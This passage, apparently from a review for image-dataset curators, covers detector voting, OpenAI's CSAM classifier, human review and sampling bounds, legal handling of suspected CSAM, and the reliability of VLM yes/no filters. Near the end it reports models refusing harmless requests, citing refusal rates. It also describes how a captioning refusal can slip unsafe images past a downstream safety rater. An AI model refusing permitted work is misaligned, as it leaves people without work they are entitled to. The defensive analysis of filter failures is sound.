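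SafeVision also reports tests on eight categories missing from its models' training data, including alcohol, gambling and cults. Each model received a definition and four examples in words. The 8B SafeVision model did about as well as the general VLMs and much better than the other guardrail models. The 2B version kept using the categories it was trained on, even when given the new definition. A curator who picks the small model to save time may therefore lose the main benefit of a written policy. These tests concern visibly harmful things, which differ from screening targets such as a picture of a clothed toddler at a birthday party. VisionHarm-C includes identity cards, but 2,213 of its 2,863 pictures come from image generators.

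### Two opposite ways to combine detectors

A curator who uses several detectors needs a rule for when they disagree. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues used a union rule, removing an image if any detector flagged it. This step removed 1.19 million images, or about 1% of the size of the finished collection. A union rule evidently doesn't have to remove a large share of a dataset if each detector flags few images, but the number removed doesn't show how many sensitive images remained.

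*SafeVision* used the opposite rule to build VisionHarm-T. A classifier first picked out possibly harmful pictures from LAION's 2021 collection. Four VLMs then judged whether each picture fit the definition of a category, and the developers kept it as a harmful example only if all four agreed. Losing a harmful picture did little damage to the training data, whereas a mislabelled harmless one would have trained the model on an error. For a curator preparing a release, missing a harmful picture is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

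Suppose there are n detectors, each with recall r and false positive rate f, and their errors are independent. The union rule, which flags an image if any detector flags it, raises recall to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ and the false positive rate to 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Requiring all the detectors to agree lowers the two rates to rⁿ and fⁿ.

The table below shows the effect for a hypothetical set of a million images, 10,000 of them sensitive, and four detectors that each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The middle column assumes independent errors. The last column assumes instead that 6% of the sensitive images are missed by every detector, perhaps because they are dark or blurred, and that all four detectors wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones. Each detector's own rates stay the same. The cells give sensitive images caught / harmless images flagged / precision.

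| Rule | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 9,000 / 49,500 / 15.4% | 9,000 / 49,500 / 15.4% |
| Any of four (union) | 9,999 / 183,639 / 5.2% | 9,400 / 106,484 / 8.1% |
| At least two of four | 9,963 / 13,879 / 41.8% | 9,397 / 32,083 / 22.7% |
| All four | 6,561 / 6 / 99.9% | 7,899 / 29,700 / 21.0% |

The union rule misses one sensitive image if the detectors' errors are independent and 600 if they are shared. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot would not reduce that number. Shared errors affect the unanimity rule even more, lowering its precision from 99.9% to 21.0%. Agreement among four models is therefore strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

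The four VLMs behind VisionHarm-T probably share many mistakes. Two of them are InternVL2.5 models of different sizes, and SafeVision is also built on InternVL2.5. A harmful picture entered the set only if the larger of the two answered "yes" to its category. When choosing among all the categories in the later test, that model was right only 53.4% of the time, so its "yes" on a single category was a weaker check than it seems.

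Requiring two flags out of four is an attractive compromise in this example. Even with shared errors, it catches only 3 fewer sensitive images than the union rule and wrongly flags less than a third as many harmless ones. *SafeVision* uses a related method in its later training rounds. It weights each model's vote and keeps a picture in the data if the weighted total passes a threshold. The weight of the model in training grows as it improves. A curator could similarly give more weight to detectors that performed better on labelled pictures from the dataset.

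Voting only makes sense among detectors for the same kind of content. A nudity detector isn't designed to flag passports, so a rule that required it to flag an image before removal would let a passport through. Across categories, the curator has to use the union rule, and the main drawback of adding layers is that false positives then accumulate. Three detectors for different categories that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless pictures would together remove up to 6% of them, without any gain in recall for passports.

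Detectors that use different evidence make fewer of the same errors. For example, a caption that mentions a daughter can reveal a child whose face is too small for an image model to detect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used detectors for both images and captions. Its best method still found only 94% of children, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions of images.

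### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

The newest and best-documented specialised detector is a classifier that looks for new CSAM. OpenAI (2026) published its model card, a document on how a model works and performs, on November 16, 2026. NCMEC helped train and test the classifier. The classifier estimates how likely an image is to be abuse material, so each organisation can set its own threshold. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated.

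Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that an image flagged by the new classifier is about twice as likely to contain abuse.

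Reviewers would see about 480 fewer harmless pictures for the same result, which is a large improvement. However, the comparison does not establish the absolute figures. A rise in precision from 1% to 2% would fit it equally well, and both tools may miss many abusive images even if they find the same number.

The first outside users report more concrete numbers. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The first is precision at a high threshold, the second depends on the company's rules for bans, and the third is recall for one type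 of image.

None of the three predicts the classifier's precision on a web-scraped dataset, where abuse images are far rarer. As ROOST notes, the model card warns about such differences. For example, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99.9% if half of the images are abusive, but only about 8% if one in 10,000 is. LAION-5B probably contained far fewer than one in 10,000, so most flags in such a collection would be false alarms even with an excellent classifier.

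The card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the worst of these results in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so images tagged as Black were roughly two and a half to four times as likely to be missed. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

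This is a serious reason not to rely on a single trained classifier. A curator could lower the threshold for all images, but that would produce more false alarms. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require another model to guess each child's race, and that model would make errors too. Adding a second classifier would help only if it had different weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that classifiers trained on other material, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, perform differently. If they are right, adding one of these to the first classifier could narrow the gap, but nobody can check this without results by group for both.

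Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, which the public would not otherwise know about. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, and their products may be better, worse or equally uneven. Punishing the first company to publish would encourage the rest to stay silent. Camille François, a co-author, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its own software, so the praise is not entirely disinterested. The argument is still sound, and it also applies to prompted VLMs, since Caetano and colleagues' untested filter may have a similar gap. But it justifies praise only for the disclosure, not for the classifier, which still misses almost four in ten of these images.

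Independent testing would be better than voluntary disclosure. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keep a verified set of abuse images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive error rates by type of image and by group, without holding the images. Dataset curators could then compare detectors that they cannot legally test themselves.

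For now, a curator has to apply to use OpenAI's classifier. It is free, but OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free program Coop provides the review queue and the reporting form, but the organisation has to supply the trained reviewers.

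## The view that people must check images before release

OpenAI requires trained reviewers, but they look only at images that its classifier has flagged. On OpenAI's own products, experts also review possible abuse only after a classifier flags it. Runway, which makes AI video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff check everything their detectors flag and that they sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

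Reviewers who see only flagged images can restore a harmless one, but they never see a sensitive one that the filter passed. Runway's 516 reports cover only what its detectors caught and its staff confirmed, so they don't show how much got through. ROOST makes the same point about the totals that child-safety hotlines publish, which reflect how much companies detect and report rather than how much abuse exists.

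A curator can't rely on a recall figure from somebody else's test to know what a filter misses in a particular dataset. Caetano and colleagues measured a recall of 99.0% on one collection and 71.7% on another with the same model and prompt. Somebody has to look at images from the dataset that the filter passed. Supporters of the third view therefore want people to check the passed images as well as the flagged ones. People can look at every passed image and remove most of the misses, or look at a random sample and estimate how many misses there are.

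### How three teams checked their images

*LENS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough published check, on a benchmark of about 3,400 photos that the researchers picked by hand from X, Instagram, Weibo and RedNote. Software first flagged pictures that probably contained faces or dense text. More than 20 trained annotators then went through every picture, flagged or not. Their written guide listed what counted as sensitive, including recognisable faces, usernames, number plates, street addresses and screens showing personal data. They blurred or masked private details where these were incidental, and dropped the picture where it made no sense without them.

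Some of the authors then checked all the blurred pictures and a random sample of the approved ones, which gave them some chance of catching the annotators' mistakes. Yao and colleagues don't say how large the sample was or what this audit found. They also don't say how many sensitive pictures the annotators found among those the software had passed, a number that would show what the manual check added. If one annotator looked at each picture, each of the 20 team members saw about 170 pictures.

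Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pix2Fact*, also had people look at every image. Their benchmark has 1,000 high-resolution photos from the free stock sites Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay. Software removed files that were too small, and then an expert removed pictures that were badly composed or off topic. In the checklist at the end of the paper, the researchers report that experts with PhD-level training manually checked all the images for safety risks and that the images contain no personally identifiable information.

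Their own examples make that hard to accept. One question asks about a car whose number plate starts with "T", so the person who wrote it could read at least part of the plate. Another example depends on the brand of a passer-by's trainers, and the paper prints a model's description of her hair, glasses, jacket and trousers. The LENS guide would have required a reviewer to consider blurring both the plate and the woman's face. A photographer who uploads a picture to a stock site can license the photo, but can't consent on behalf of the passers-by in it.

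Each finished question took 35 to 40 minutes on average, and two more people with doctoral-level training reviewed it. The experts probably studied these pictures more closely than any privacy reviewer would, but they were looking for small details that would make a difficult question. A human check of every image does little to protect privacy unless the reviewers have a list of what to look for and are told to remove it.

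A third team checked only a sample, and looked for questions that didn't match their pictures rather than for sensitive content. *Multi-PA*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), tests how VLMs handle private information, so many of its pictures are meant to contain some. The researchers generated questions from templates, which sometimes produced nonsense, such as a question about the details in a passport when the photo showed only part of the cover. Software removed these cases, about 22% of the original data. People then checked a random sample of about 1% of the remaining data and found mismatches in fewer than 5% of the cases they checked.

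A 5% error rate is good enough for a benchmark, where a bad question only adds noise to the scores. It is far too high for a privacy check, because it would mean 50,000 errors in a release of a million images. A curator who reads that a dataset had "a 1% human spot check" should therefore ask what the people were checking for, and what they could have concluded if they had found nothing.

### What a clean sample can establish

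In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000,000 images, 1%, or 10,000, are sensitive. A filter with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 9,500 sensitive images and 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 8.8%, since only 9,500 of the 108,500 flagged images are sensitive. It would pass the other 891,500 images, including 500 sensitive ones.

If people check only the flagged images, they can put up to 99,000 harmless pictures back into the dataset, but all 500 misses go out with the release. Suppose that they also check 3,000 of the passed images at random. Only about one passed image in 1,800 is sensitive, so they should expect to find one or two. The chance that they find none is

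(1 − 500/891,500)^3,000 ≈ 0.19

So about 19% of the time, a careful and honest check would find no sensitive images, and the curator might conclude that the filter had caught them all.

If a curator checks a random sample of n passed images and finds none that are sensitive, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the share of all passed images that are sensitive. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. The curator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

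For 3,000 images, the bound is 0.1%, or about 890 of the 891,500 passed images. That is consistent with the 500 sensitive images actually among them. The bound is far above zero, but it is still useful. If reviewers have confirmed 9,500 sensitive images among the flagged ones, and the filter missed at most 890, its recall is at least 9,500/10,390, or about 91%. This lower bound is measured on the dataset that the curator wants to release, and reviewers had to check only 3,000 images beyond the flagged ones.

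A sample that does contain sensitive images gives a rough estimate of how many remain. If the reviewers find two in 3,000, the best guess is that about 590 remain among all the passed images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 2,100. The curator should then improve the filter or check more images, because removing only those two would probably leave hundreds of sensitive images that nobody has looked at in the published dataset.

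The rule also shows why the percentage of images reviewed is a poor description of a check. If reviewers find no sensitive images in a 1% sample, the dataset could still contain up to about 300, whatever its size. The upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by the sample size, and multiplying that by a dataset 100 times as large as the sample gives 300. That would be almost 1% of a collection of 32,000 images. It would be an excellent result for a billion images, but reviewers would have to look at ten million to get it.

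Sampling works well for discovering that a filter is bad, but it is a very inefficient way to prove that a release is clean, because reviewers must check a great many images to bring the bound close to zero. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 50 sensitive images remain in the example, they would need to check a sample of more than 50,000 and find no sensitive images in it. If only one remained, they would have to check 95% of the passed images, about 847,000, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

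Curators can find more of the misses by reviewing the images most likely to be sensitive instead of a random sample. Suppose a second detector flags 2% of the passed images, about 17,800, and these include 300 of the 500 misses. Reviewers who check the flagged images will find a sensitive one about once in every 60 images, compared with once in 1,800 in a random sample. But the rule of three holds only for random samples, so finding no sensitive images in a selected set is weak evidence about the rest. Curators therefore need a random sample to estimate the number of misses and a targeted review to find them, and they have to keep the two sets of results separate.

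### Reviewers make mistakes too

So far the example assumes that reviewers recognise every sensitive image they see. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having three computer science experts judge 1,000 samples from a set in which half the images contained private information. The experts answered 94.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the 27 tested, scored 75.0%, and Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 65.6%. Guessing would score 50%.

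People's large lead supports the third view for those models, but it doesn't show how people compare with the strongest models of late 2026. People also had an error rate of 5.7%, although some of those errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

This example assumes that reviewers have an error rate of 5.7% on sensitive and harmless images alike. If one reviewer alone can clear a flagged image, about 540 of the 9,500 sensitive images that the filter caught will go back into the dataset, which is more than the filter missed. The table compares this procedure with some others, assuming that two reviewers' errors are independent of each other and of the filter's.

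| Procedure | Looks by people | Sensitive images released | Harmless images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 500 | 99,000 |
| One reviewer can clear a flagged image | 108,500 | 1,040 | 5,640 |
| Two reviewers must both clear it | 202,400 | 530 | 10,960 |
| Two must clear it, and one checks every passed image | 1,093,900 | 60 | 61,750 |

Having a single reviewer check only the flagged images retains much more data, but the release then contains twice as many sensitive images as the filter's raw output. A curator may still sincerely describe this dataset as "human-verified". Requiring a second person to agree before an image is restored prevents nearly all of this increase and still recovers 88,000 of the 99,000 harmless images that were flagged, but it requires about 94,000 more image checks.

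The last row shows the strict version of the third view. It cuts the number of released sensitive images from 500 to about 60, which is a good reason to check every image. However, the reviewers also wrongly remove about 51,000 harmless images that the filter had passed. The curator could ask for a second opinion on the images the reviewers remove, but this would let a few sensitive ones back into the dataset.

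The real figures would probably be worse. Half the images in Zhang and colleagues' test were private, compared with one in 1,800 among the passed images here. Psychologists who study visual search, including airport baggage screening, have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After a thousand harmless pictures, a reviewer starts to expect another. If reviewers spot only 70% of the rare sensitive images, a clean sample of 3,000 limits the misses to about 1,270 rather than about 890.

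Airports deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' queues, and dataset curators can do something similar. Staff can photograph their own bank cards, or use holiday pictures from consenting families, and mix them with the passed images without telling reviewers which are planted. The share of planted images that reviewers catch estimates their recall. Planting images also keeps targets from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking. The method can't cover abuse images, which nobody can lawfully plant, and it can't settle doubtful cases, such as images of teenagers, on which reviewers may disagree.

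### Cost, privacy and harm to reviewers

The obvious objection is the time required. At five seconds per image, looking once at each of the 108,500 flagged images takes about 150 hours. The 891,500 passed images take another 1,240 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Checking MONET's 103.8 million images would take about 72 person-years, and checking LAION-5B would take about 4,000. Five seconds is also optimistic for detailed photos. The average picture in *Pix2Fact* has 21 megapixels and an ordinary full-HD screen shows about two, so a reviewer would need about ten screenfuls to see one picture at full size.

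Supporters of human verification can reply that nobody is obliged to release a billion images. This reply is strong for benchmarks. At the same pace, one person could look through all of *LENS* in about five hours, and few research groups can plausibly say that they lack the time. The reply is weak for collections meant for training image generators, which need a huge number of images. People can only check samples of these collections, and the rule of three limits what the curator can claim afterwards. A clean sample of 3,000 gives the same bound of 0.1% for a billion images as for a million, so a collection of a billion could still include up to a million sensitive images.

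Checking images after release takes less work. Yao and colleagues give an email address for complaints and promise to remove material that raises privacy or copyright concerns. Any curator should offer this, but it relies on people finding out that they are in the dataset, and by then strangers may have copied their pictures.

The second objection is that human review exposes private images to more strangers. Someone whose intimate photo ended up in a scraped dataset did not agree to its release or to a review team looking at it. Sending the images to a crowdsourcing company would be worse, since the curator would be disclosing them to outsiders, which the review is meant to prevent. A filter that runs on the curator's own computer can delete the images it flags without anyone seeing them.

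This objection is much stronger against checking flagged images than against checking passed ones. In the example, people who check the flagged images see up to 9,500 sensitive pictures, mainly to recover harmless ones. People who check a random 3,000 of the passed images see one or two. For intimate images, then, the sensible policy is to delete what the filter flags without looking and use the reviewers' time to check what it passed, which is nearly the opposite of the usual policy. The curator loses some harmless data this way. Reviewers do little harm by seeing number plates or receipts, so there is more reason to check flagged images of that kind and keep whatever is usable.

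The most serious objection is that checking images can harm the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The settlement does not prove that the work caused these conditions, and professional moderators see far more disturbing material than someone checking street photos. But a web-scraped dataset can contain anything, and the people who check it are often less prepared. Some are students, who have not agreed to look at sexual violence when they sign up to work on street scenes. Yao and colleagues, for example, recruited more than 50 students to write and label questions for *LENS*.

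If a better filter flags fewer harmless pictures but finds just as much abuse, reviewers still see as many abusive images, with fewer breaks between them, which may well be harder to bear.

In its guidance for developers, OpenAI recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, along with tools that limit unnecessary exposure. Such tools can show images small, in grey or blurred until the reviewer chooses to see more. These measures make review less accurate, because a blurred thumbnail hides the small face or card number the reviewer needs to find. A curator can reduce this conflict between protection and accuracy by running a nudity or violence detector first and keeping the images it flags out of the general queue. Reviewers looking for passports then work mostly with ordinary pictures at full size.

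### Why suspected CSAM is different

Reviewers miss fewer passports and holiday photos when they look at more images. Viewing CSAM, however, is a legal problem, and as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, it also revictimises the children shown. Ordinary reviewers should therefore never go looking for it. In particular, they should not pull out the most suspicious images and check them by eye, although this works well for passports. Hash matching should come before anybody opens a picture, and the search for new material should be left to organisations with legal permission.

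Curators can possess abuse images without knowing it. 404 Media quotes the Stanford report's conclusion that anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B's pictures, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the NudeNet dataset or a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the NudeNet dataset itself, presumably without knowing it contained abuse images.

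404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, after he uploaded a widely used research dataset to his Google Drive, unaware that it contained CSAM. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal from the academic file-sharing site that distributed it, but he could not get into his accounts for months.

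An automated scan of uploaded files can recognise an abuse image, but it can't determine why someone has it. That is a good reason not to copy an unscreened dataset to cloud storage or send it to a VLM on another company's servers. A curator who sends a million scraped pictures to such a model to ask whether each shows a child may be transmitting illegal images to an outside company. The exceptions are services built for this purpose, such as PhotoDNA or OpenAI's classifier, which accept such material under agreed conditions. Running the model locally avoids the transmission, but the curator still possesses any illegal images in the dataset.

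American law gives an accidental finder only a narrow defence. Under section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code, people charged with possession can defend themselves by showing that they had fewer than three images and acted promptly and in good faith. They must either have taken reasonable steps to destroy the images or have reported them to law enforcement and given it access, without keeping the images or letting anyone else see them. A curator who finds three images cannot use this defence. Its wording also excludes a curator who shows an image to a colleague for a second opinion, which is good practice for other kinds of sensitive image. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to create a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM. OpenAI would itself benefit from this rule, but the request suggests that even a company with many lawyers considers the present protection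 insufficient.

Research groups therefore need legal advice before a review begins, and a procedure that every reviewer knows. A reviewer who finds a suspected image should close it and stop reviewing that part of the dataset. They should not take a screenshot, forward the image or search for similar ones to confirm the suspicion. They should record its file name, link or row number and tell the person the group has chosen to handle such cases. That person blocks access to the file and contacts the authorities. OpenAI similarly advises developers to decide in advance who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who makes decisions, and to keep records for the police. Local law takes priority over this guidance, which OpenAI says is not legal advice.

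In the United States, section 2258A of title 18 requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know of it. A university group that only publishes a dataset may not count as a provider, but anyone can use the tipline. The Canadian centre runs Canada's national tipline, Cybertip.ca, and the Internet Watch Foundation takes reports in Britain. Elsewhere, the curator should contact the national hotline or the police.

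The curator should report where the image is and how they came across it, and should not include a copy unless the authority asks for one through its own secure channel. Most reports from online services identify the user who uploaded the file, but a dataset curator usually has no user to name, so the original link and the file's fingerprint are the most useful details. The curator should also ask whether to delete or preserve the file, because deleting it can destroy evidence and keeping it prolongs possession.

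The Canadian Centre for Child Protection would like much of this checking to happen earlier. It recommends that people who distribute datasets work with authorities or with organisations able to verify images, and give users a way to report what they find. It also wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's images come from before they approve it. A board that asked this about NudeNet, which had been available for download since June 2019, would at least have learned that its pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites.

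## Whether a one-word answer can be relied on

A one-question filter keeps or removes each image based on a model's one-word answer. Supporters of these filters have to show that the answer is right often enough, while supporters of purpose-built classifiers expect those to be right more often. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, by Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, tests both claims on the same images. "Zero-shot" means that the models were not trained for the task.

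The images come from two public datasets with human labels. A third of the 6,912 test images in IPD and a quarter of the 1,796 in PrivacyAlert are private. Baia and colleagues tested three open VLMs from 2023 and 2024: LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM-Llama. They compared these with several trained classifiers, including S2P, a small image model that uses the type of scene to predict whether an image is private.

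### One model, two prompts

The first prompt was "Is this image likely to contain private information? Answer [Yes] or [No]." The second was adapted from the instructions given to PrivacyAlert's human annotators. The model was told to imagine that it had taken the photos, knew the people in them and was about to post them on a social network. It then had to answer "[Private]" if only the owner and a few trusted people should see the image, and "[Public]" otherwise.

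The table gives recall / false positive rate / accuracy in percent. The false positive rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Model and prompt | IPD | PrivacyAlert |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first prompt | 70.5 / 27.9 / 71.5 | 89.3 / 42.6 / 65.4 |
| LLaVA, second prompt | 10.2 / 6.2 / 65.9 | 51.6 / 8.5 / 81.5 |
| Phi, first prompt, unclear replies count as private | 31.7 / 6.6 / 72.9 | 42.9 / 9.3 / 78.7 |
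| Phi, first prompt, unclear replies count as public | 23.7 / 3.9 / 72.0 | 25.8 / 5.6 / 77.2 |
| MiniCPM, first prompt, unclear replies count as private | 91.2 / 94.2 / 34.3 | 82.4 / 92.2 / 26.5 |
| MiniCPM, first prompt, unclear replies count as public | 1.6 / 0.4 / 66.9 | 5.1 / 0.7 / 75.7 |
| S2P | 72.4 / 11.5 / 83.1 | 63.1 / 12.3 / 81.5 |
| Passing every image | 0 / 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 0 / 75.0 |

On IPD, changing the prompt cut LLaVA's recall from 70.5% to 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 65.9%. With the second prompt, LLaVA missed about 1,390 more private images but correctly passed about 1,000 more public ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of image equally, so the gain offset most of the loss. A program that passed every image would have had an accuracy of 66.7%, higher than LLaVA's with the second prompt.

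Accuracy is even more misleading on PrivacyAlert, where it rose from 65.4% to 81.5% while recall fell from 89.3% to 51.6%. A curator who chose the more accurate prompt would have missed 218 of the 450 private images instead of 48.

Some of LLaVA's drop may reflect the second prompt's narrower definition of "private". A picture of friends on a beach, for example, contains personal information, but many people would happily post it. This explanation is weaker for PrivacyAlert, whose annotators followed the rule that the second prompt is based on. LLaVA still missed nearly half of the images they had called private.

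The labels are also imperfect. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (Samson, Barazani and colleagues, 2024) reports that an object detector found people in 540 of 1,254 PrivacyAlert images labelled public, although the dataset defines people as private. Every recall figure on PrivacyAlert is therefore approximate. But bad labels can't explain the gap between the prompts, since both were tested on the same images with the same labels.

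The results for S2P support the second view, though less decisively than Baia and colleagues suggest. On IPD, S2P had slightly higher recall than LLaVA with the better prompt and less than half the false positive rate. On PrivacyAlert, it found far fewer private images but also flagged far fewer public ones. Baia and colleagues rank the models by balanced accuracy, which puts S2P ahead by two percentage points, but a curator who cares most about recall might prefer LLaVA. A fairer comparison would lower S2P's threshold until it flagged 42.6% of the public images, as LLaVA did, and then compare recall. S2P clearly needs less computing power. It took about 9 milliseconds per image, while LLaVA took about half a second on a much more powerful processor.

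Even prompts that ask the same question can produce different results. Samson and colleagues asked eleven models whether an image contains private information, using four wordings of the question. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if they are no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. LLaVA scored between 0.52 and 0.69 on their own set of 320 images. Otter, an older open model, scored 0.29 with one wording and −0.87 with another. Otter seems to have reversed its labels, as the Mistral-based LLaVA did under longer prompts. However, Samson and colleagues counted any reply without a "Yes" or "No" as a mistake, so Otter may instead have given replies with neither word.

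### Replies that are neither "Yes" nor "No"

LLaVA's replies always followed the format, but MiniCPM and Phi often wrote sentences instead. Baia and colleagues treated a reply as unclear if their program found neither or both of the permitted answers in it. They calculated the results twice, first counting unclear replies as private and then as public.

With the first prompt, MiniCPM gave unclear replies to 92.4% of the IPD images. Its recall was 91.2% if those replies counted as private and 1.6% if they counted as public. Counting unclear replies as private also flagged 94.2% of the public images, so the high recall is misleading. The program's default for unclear replies, rather than MiniCPM's judgement, produced nearly all of these results.

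Many of the replies were probably clear to a human reader. In one published example, MiniCPM begins with "No, the image is not likely to contain private information" and goes on to describe a couple outdoors. The program looked for this model's answer in square brackets, so under its rule this reply was unclear. A more tolerant program would have recovered some answers, but it can also introduce errors. For example, a search for the letters "no" also matches "know" and "cannot".

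The default for unclear replies matters even when they are rare. Phi gave 127 unclear replies on PrivacyAlert, or 7.1%, but 77 were about private images, which make up a quarter of the dataset. Counting unclear replies as private raised recall from 25.8% to 42.9% and wrongly flagged only 50 more public images. An unclear reply is therefore evidence that an image is sensitive. Poor image quality makes such replies more common. When Baia and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, Phi's unclear replies rose to 601. Most of the types of damage they tried affected LLaVA less, and the answers that did change mostly went from public to private.

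GPT-4 refused to respond to any of the nudity images in Samson and colleagues' test, so they left that category out of its overall score. A filter that removed only images with a "Yes" would have kept all of those images.

The safe default is to keep an image only if the reply is exactly the word that means "harmless", such as "No". The program flags everything else, including refusals, empty replies from a provider's content filter and answers cut off at the length limit. It should retry requests that fail because of a lost connection, since that has nothing to do with the image, but it should not keep retrying a refused request until the model happens to answer "No".

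A filter that passes text from one model call to the next needs this rule at every step. *Spook the Machine* (2026) describes a game in which one call turns an image into a text description and a second call, to GPT-4o, rates the description for violence, sexual content and other problems. If the first call produces an apology instead of a description, the second has only the apology to rate, and it contains nothing objectionable. The developers therefore instructed GPT-4o to rate such an image as unsafe in every category. Checking for refusals in ordinary code would be safer still, since GPT-4o might not follow the instruction.

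The number of harmless images lost to the safe default depends on how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple, harmless questions. Only Anthropic's models refused any, in at most 1.9% of attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 also reached its length limit in 2.0% of attempts. If screening prompts led to similar rates, the default would remove up to about 20,000 harmless images per million. Most curators could accept that, but at MiniCPM's rate of 92% they would lose almost the whole dataset and would have to change the prompt or the program that reads the replies. Curators should publish the share of unclear replies and how they counted them, because a recall figure can mean very little without this information.

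### The probabilities behind the word

Even a clear "Yes" doesn't identify what in the picture is sensitive. A curator who knew that the problem in a street photo was a bank card on a café table, not the dozen passers-by, could blur the card and keep the photo. The answer also doesn't include a reason or indicate how sensitive the image is, so a passport that fills the frame gets the same "Yes" as a half-legible number plate.

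Asking for a number instead of a word doesn't necessarily show how sensitive an image is. When Samson and colleagues asked models for a privacy score from 1 to 5, every model used only two of the values.

A better source is the set of probabilities that the model calculates before it writes its first word. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 30%, "No" has 50% and all other words share the rest. The model will usually write "No", but the curator can calculate a score:

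score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

With a threshold of 0.2, the program flags this image, which it would have kept based on the one-word answer. The method can also be used outside privacy screening. For example, *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the probability of "Yes" to decide which of several descriptions best fits an image.

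*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a guardrail model from Google, uses a more elaborate formula:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

Setting T above 1 moves extreme scores towards 0.5. If T is 2 and α is 0, probabilities of 90% for "Yes" and 10% for "No" give a score of 0.75 instead of 0.9. α matters when neither word is likely, perhaps because the model is about to write a refusal. With probabilities of 0.01% for "Yes" and 0.03% for "No", the simple formula gives 0.25, which looks like a fairly confident "No". With α at 0.01 and T at 1, the score is about 0.5, which reflects how little the two probabilities differ.

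Google's team found that the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, fell by only 0.8% when they used the words "Yes" and "No" directly instead of the best threshold. A threshold can still be worth using because its main benefit is that it lets the curator trade precision for recall, and F1 doesn't measure that benefit.

The scores of general models need more caution because they change with the wording of the question. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven open VLMs on two collections of safe and unsafe content, using 15 wordings of the same question. Across wordings, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. An image with an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 will score below 0.25 or above 0.75 on many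 of the wordings.

The scores were also much too confident. With a typical prompt, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. On a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, every model did worse with such a prompt than if every input had been given a score of 0.5.

Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings required no labelled images, and on that same measure the average beat even the best single wording in 13 of 14 comparisons. Averaging three wordings gave about 60% of the improvement over a typical prompt and took three times as much computation as using one. Even with averaging, the models were not good at the task. Given one unsafe and one safe input, the 15-wording average ranked the unsafe one higher only about 73% of the time.

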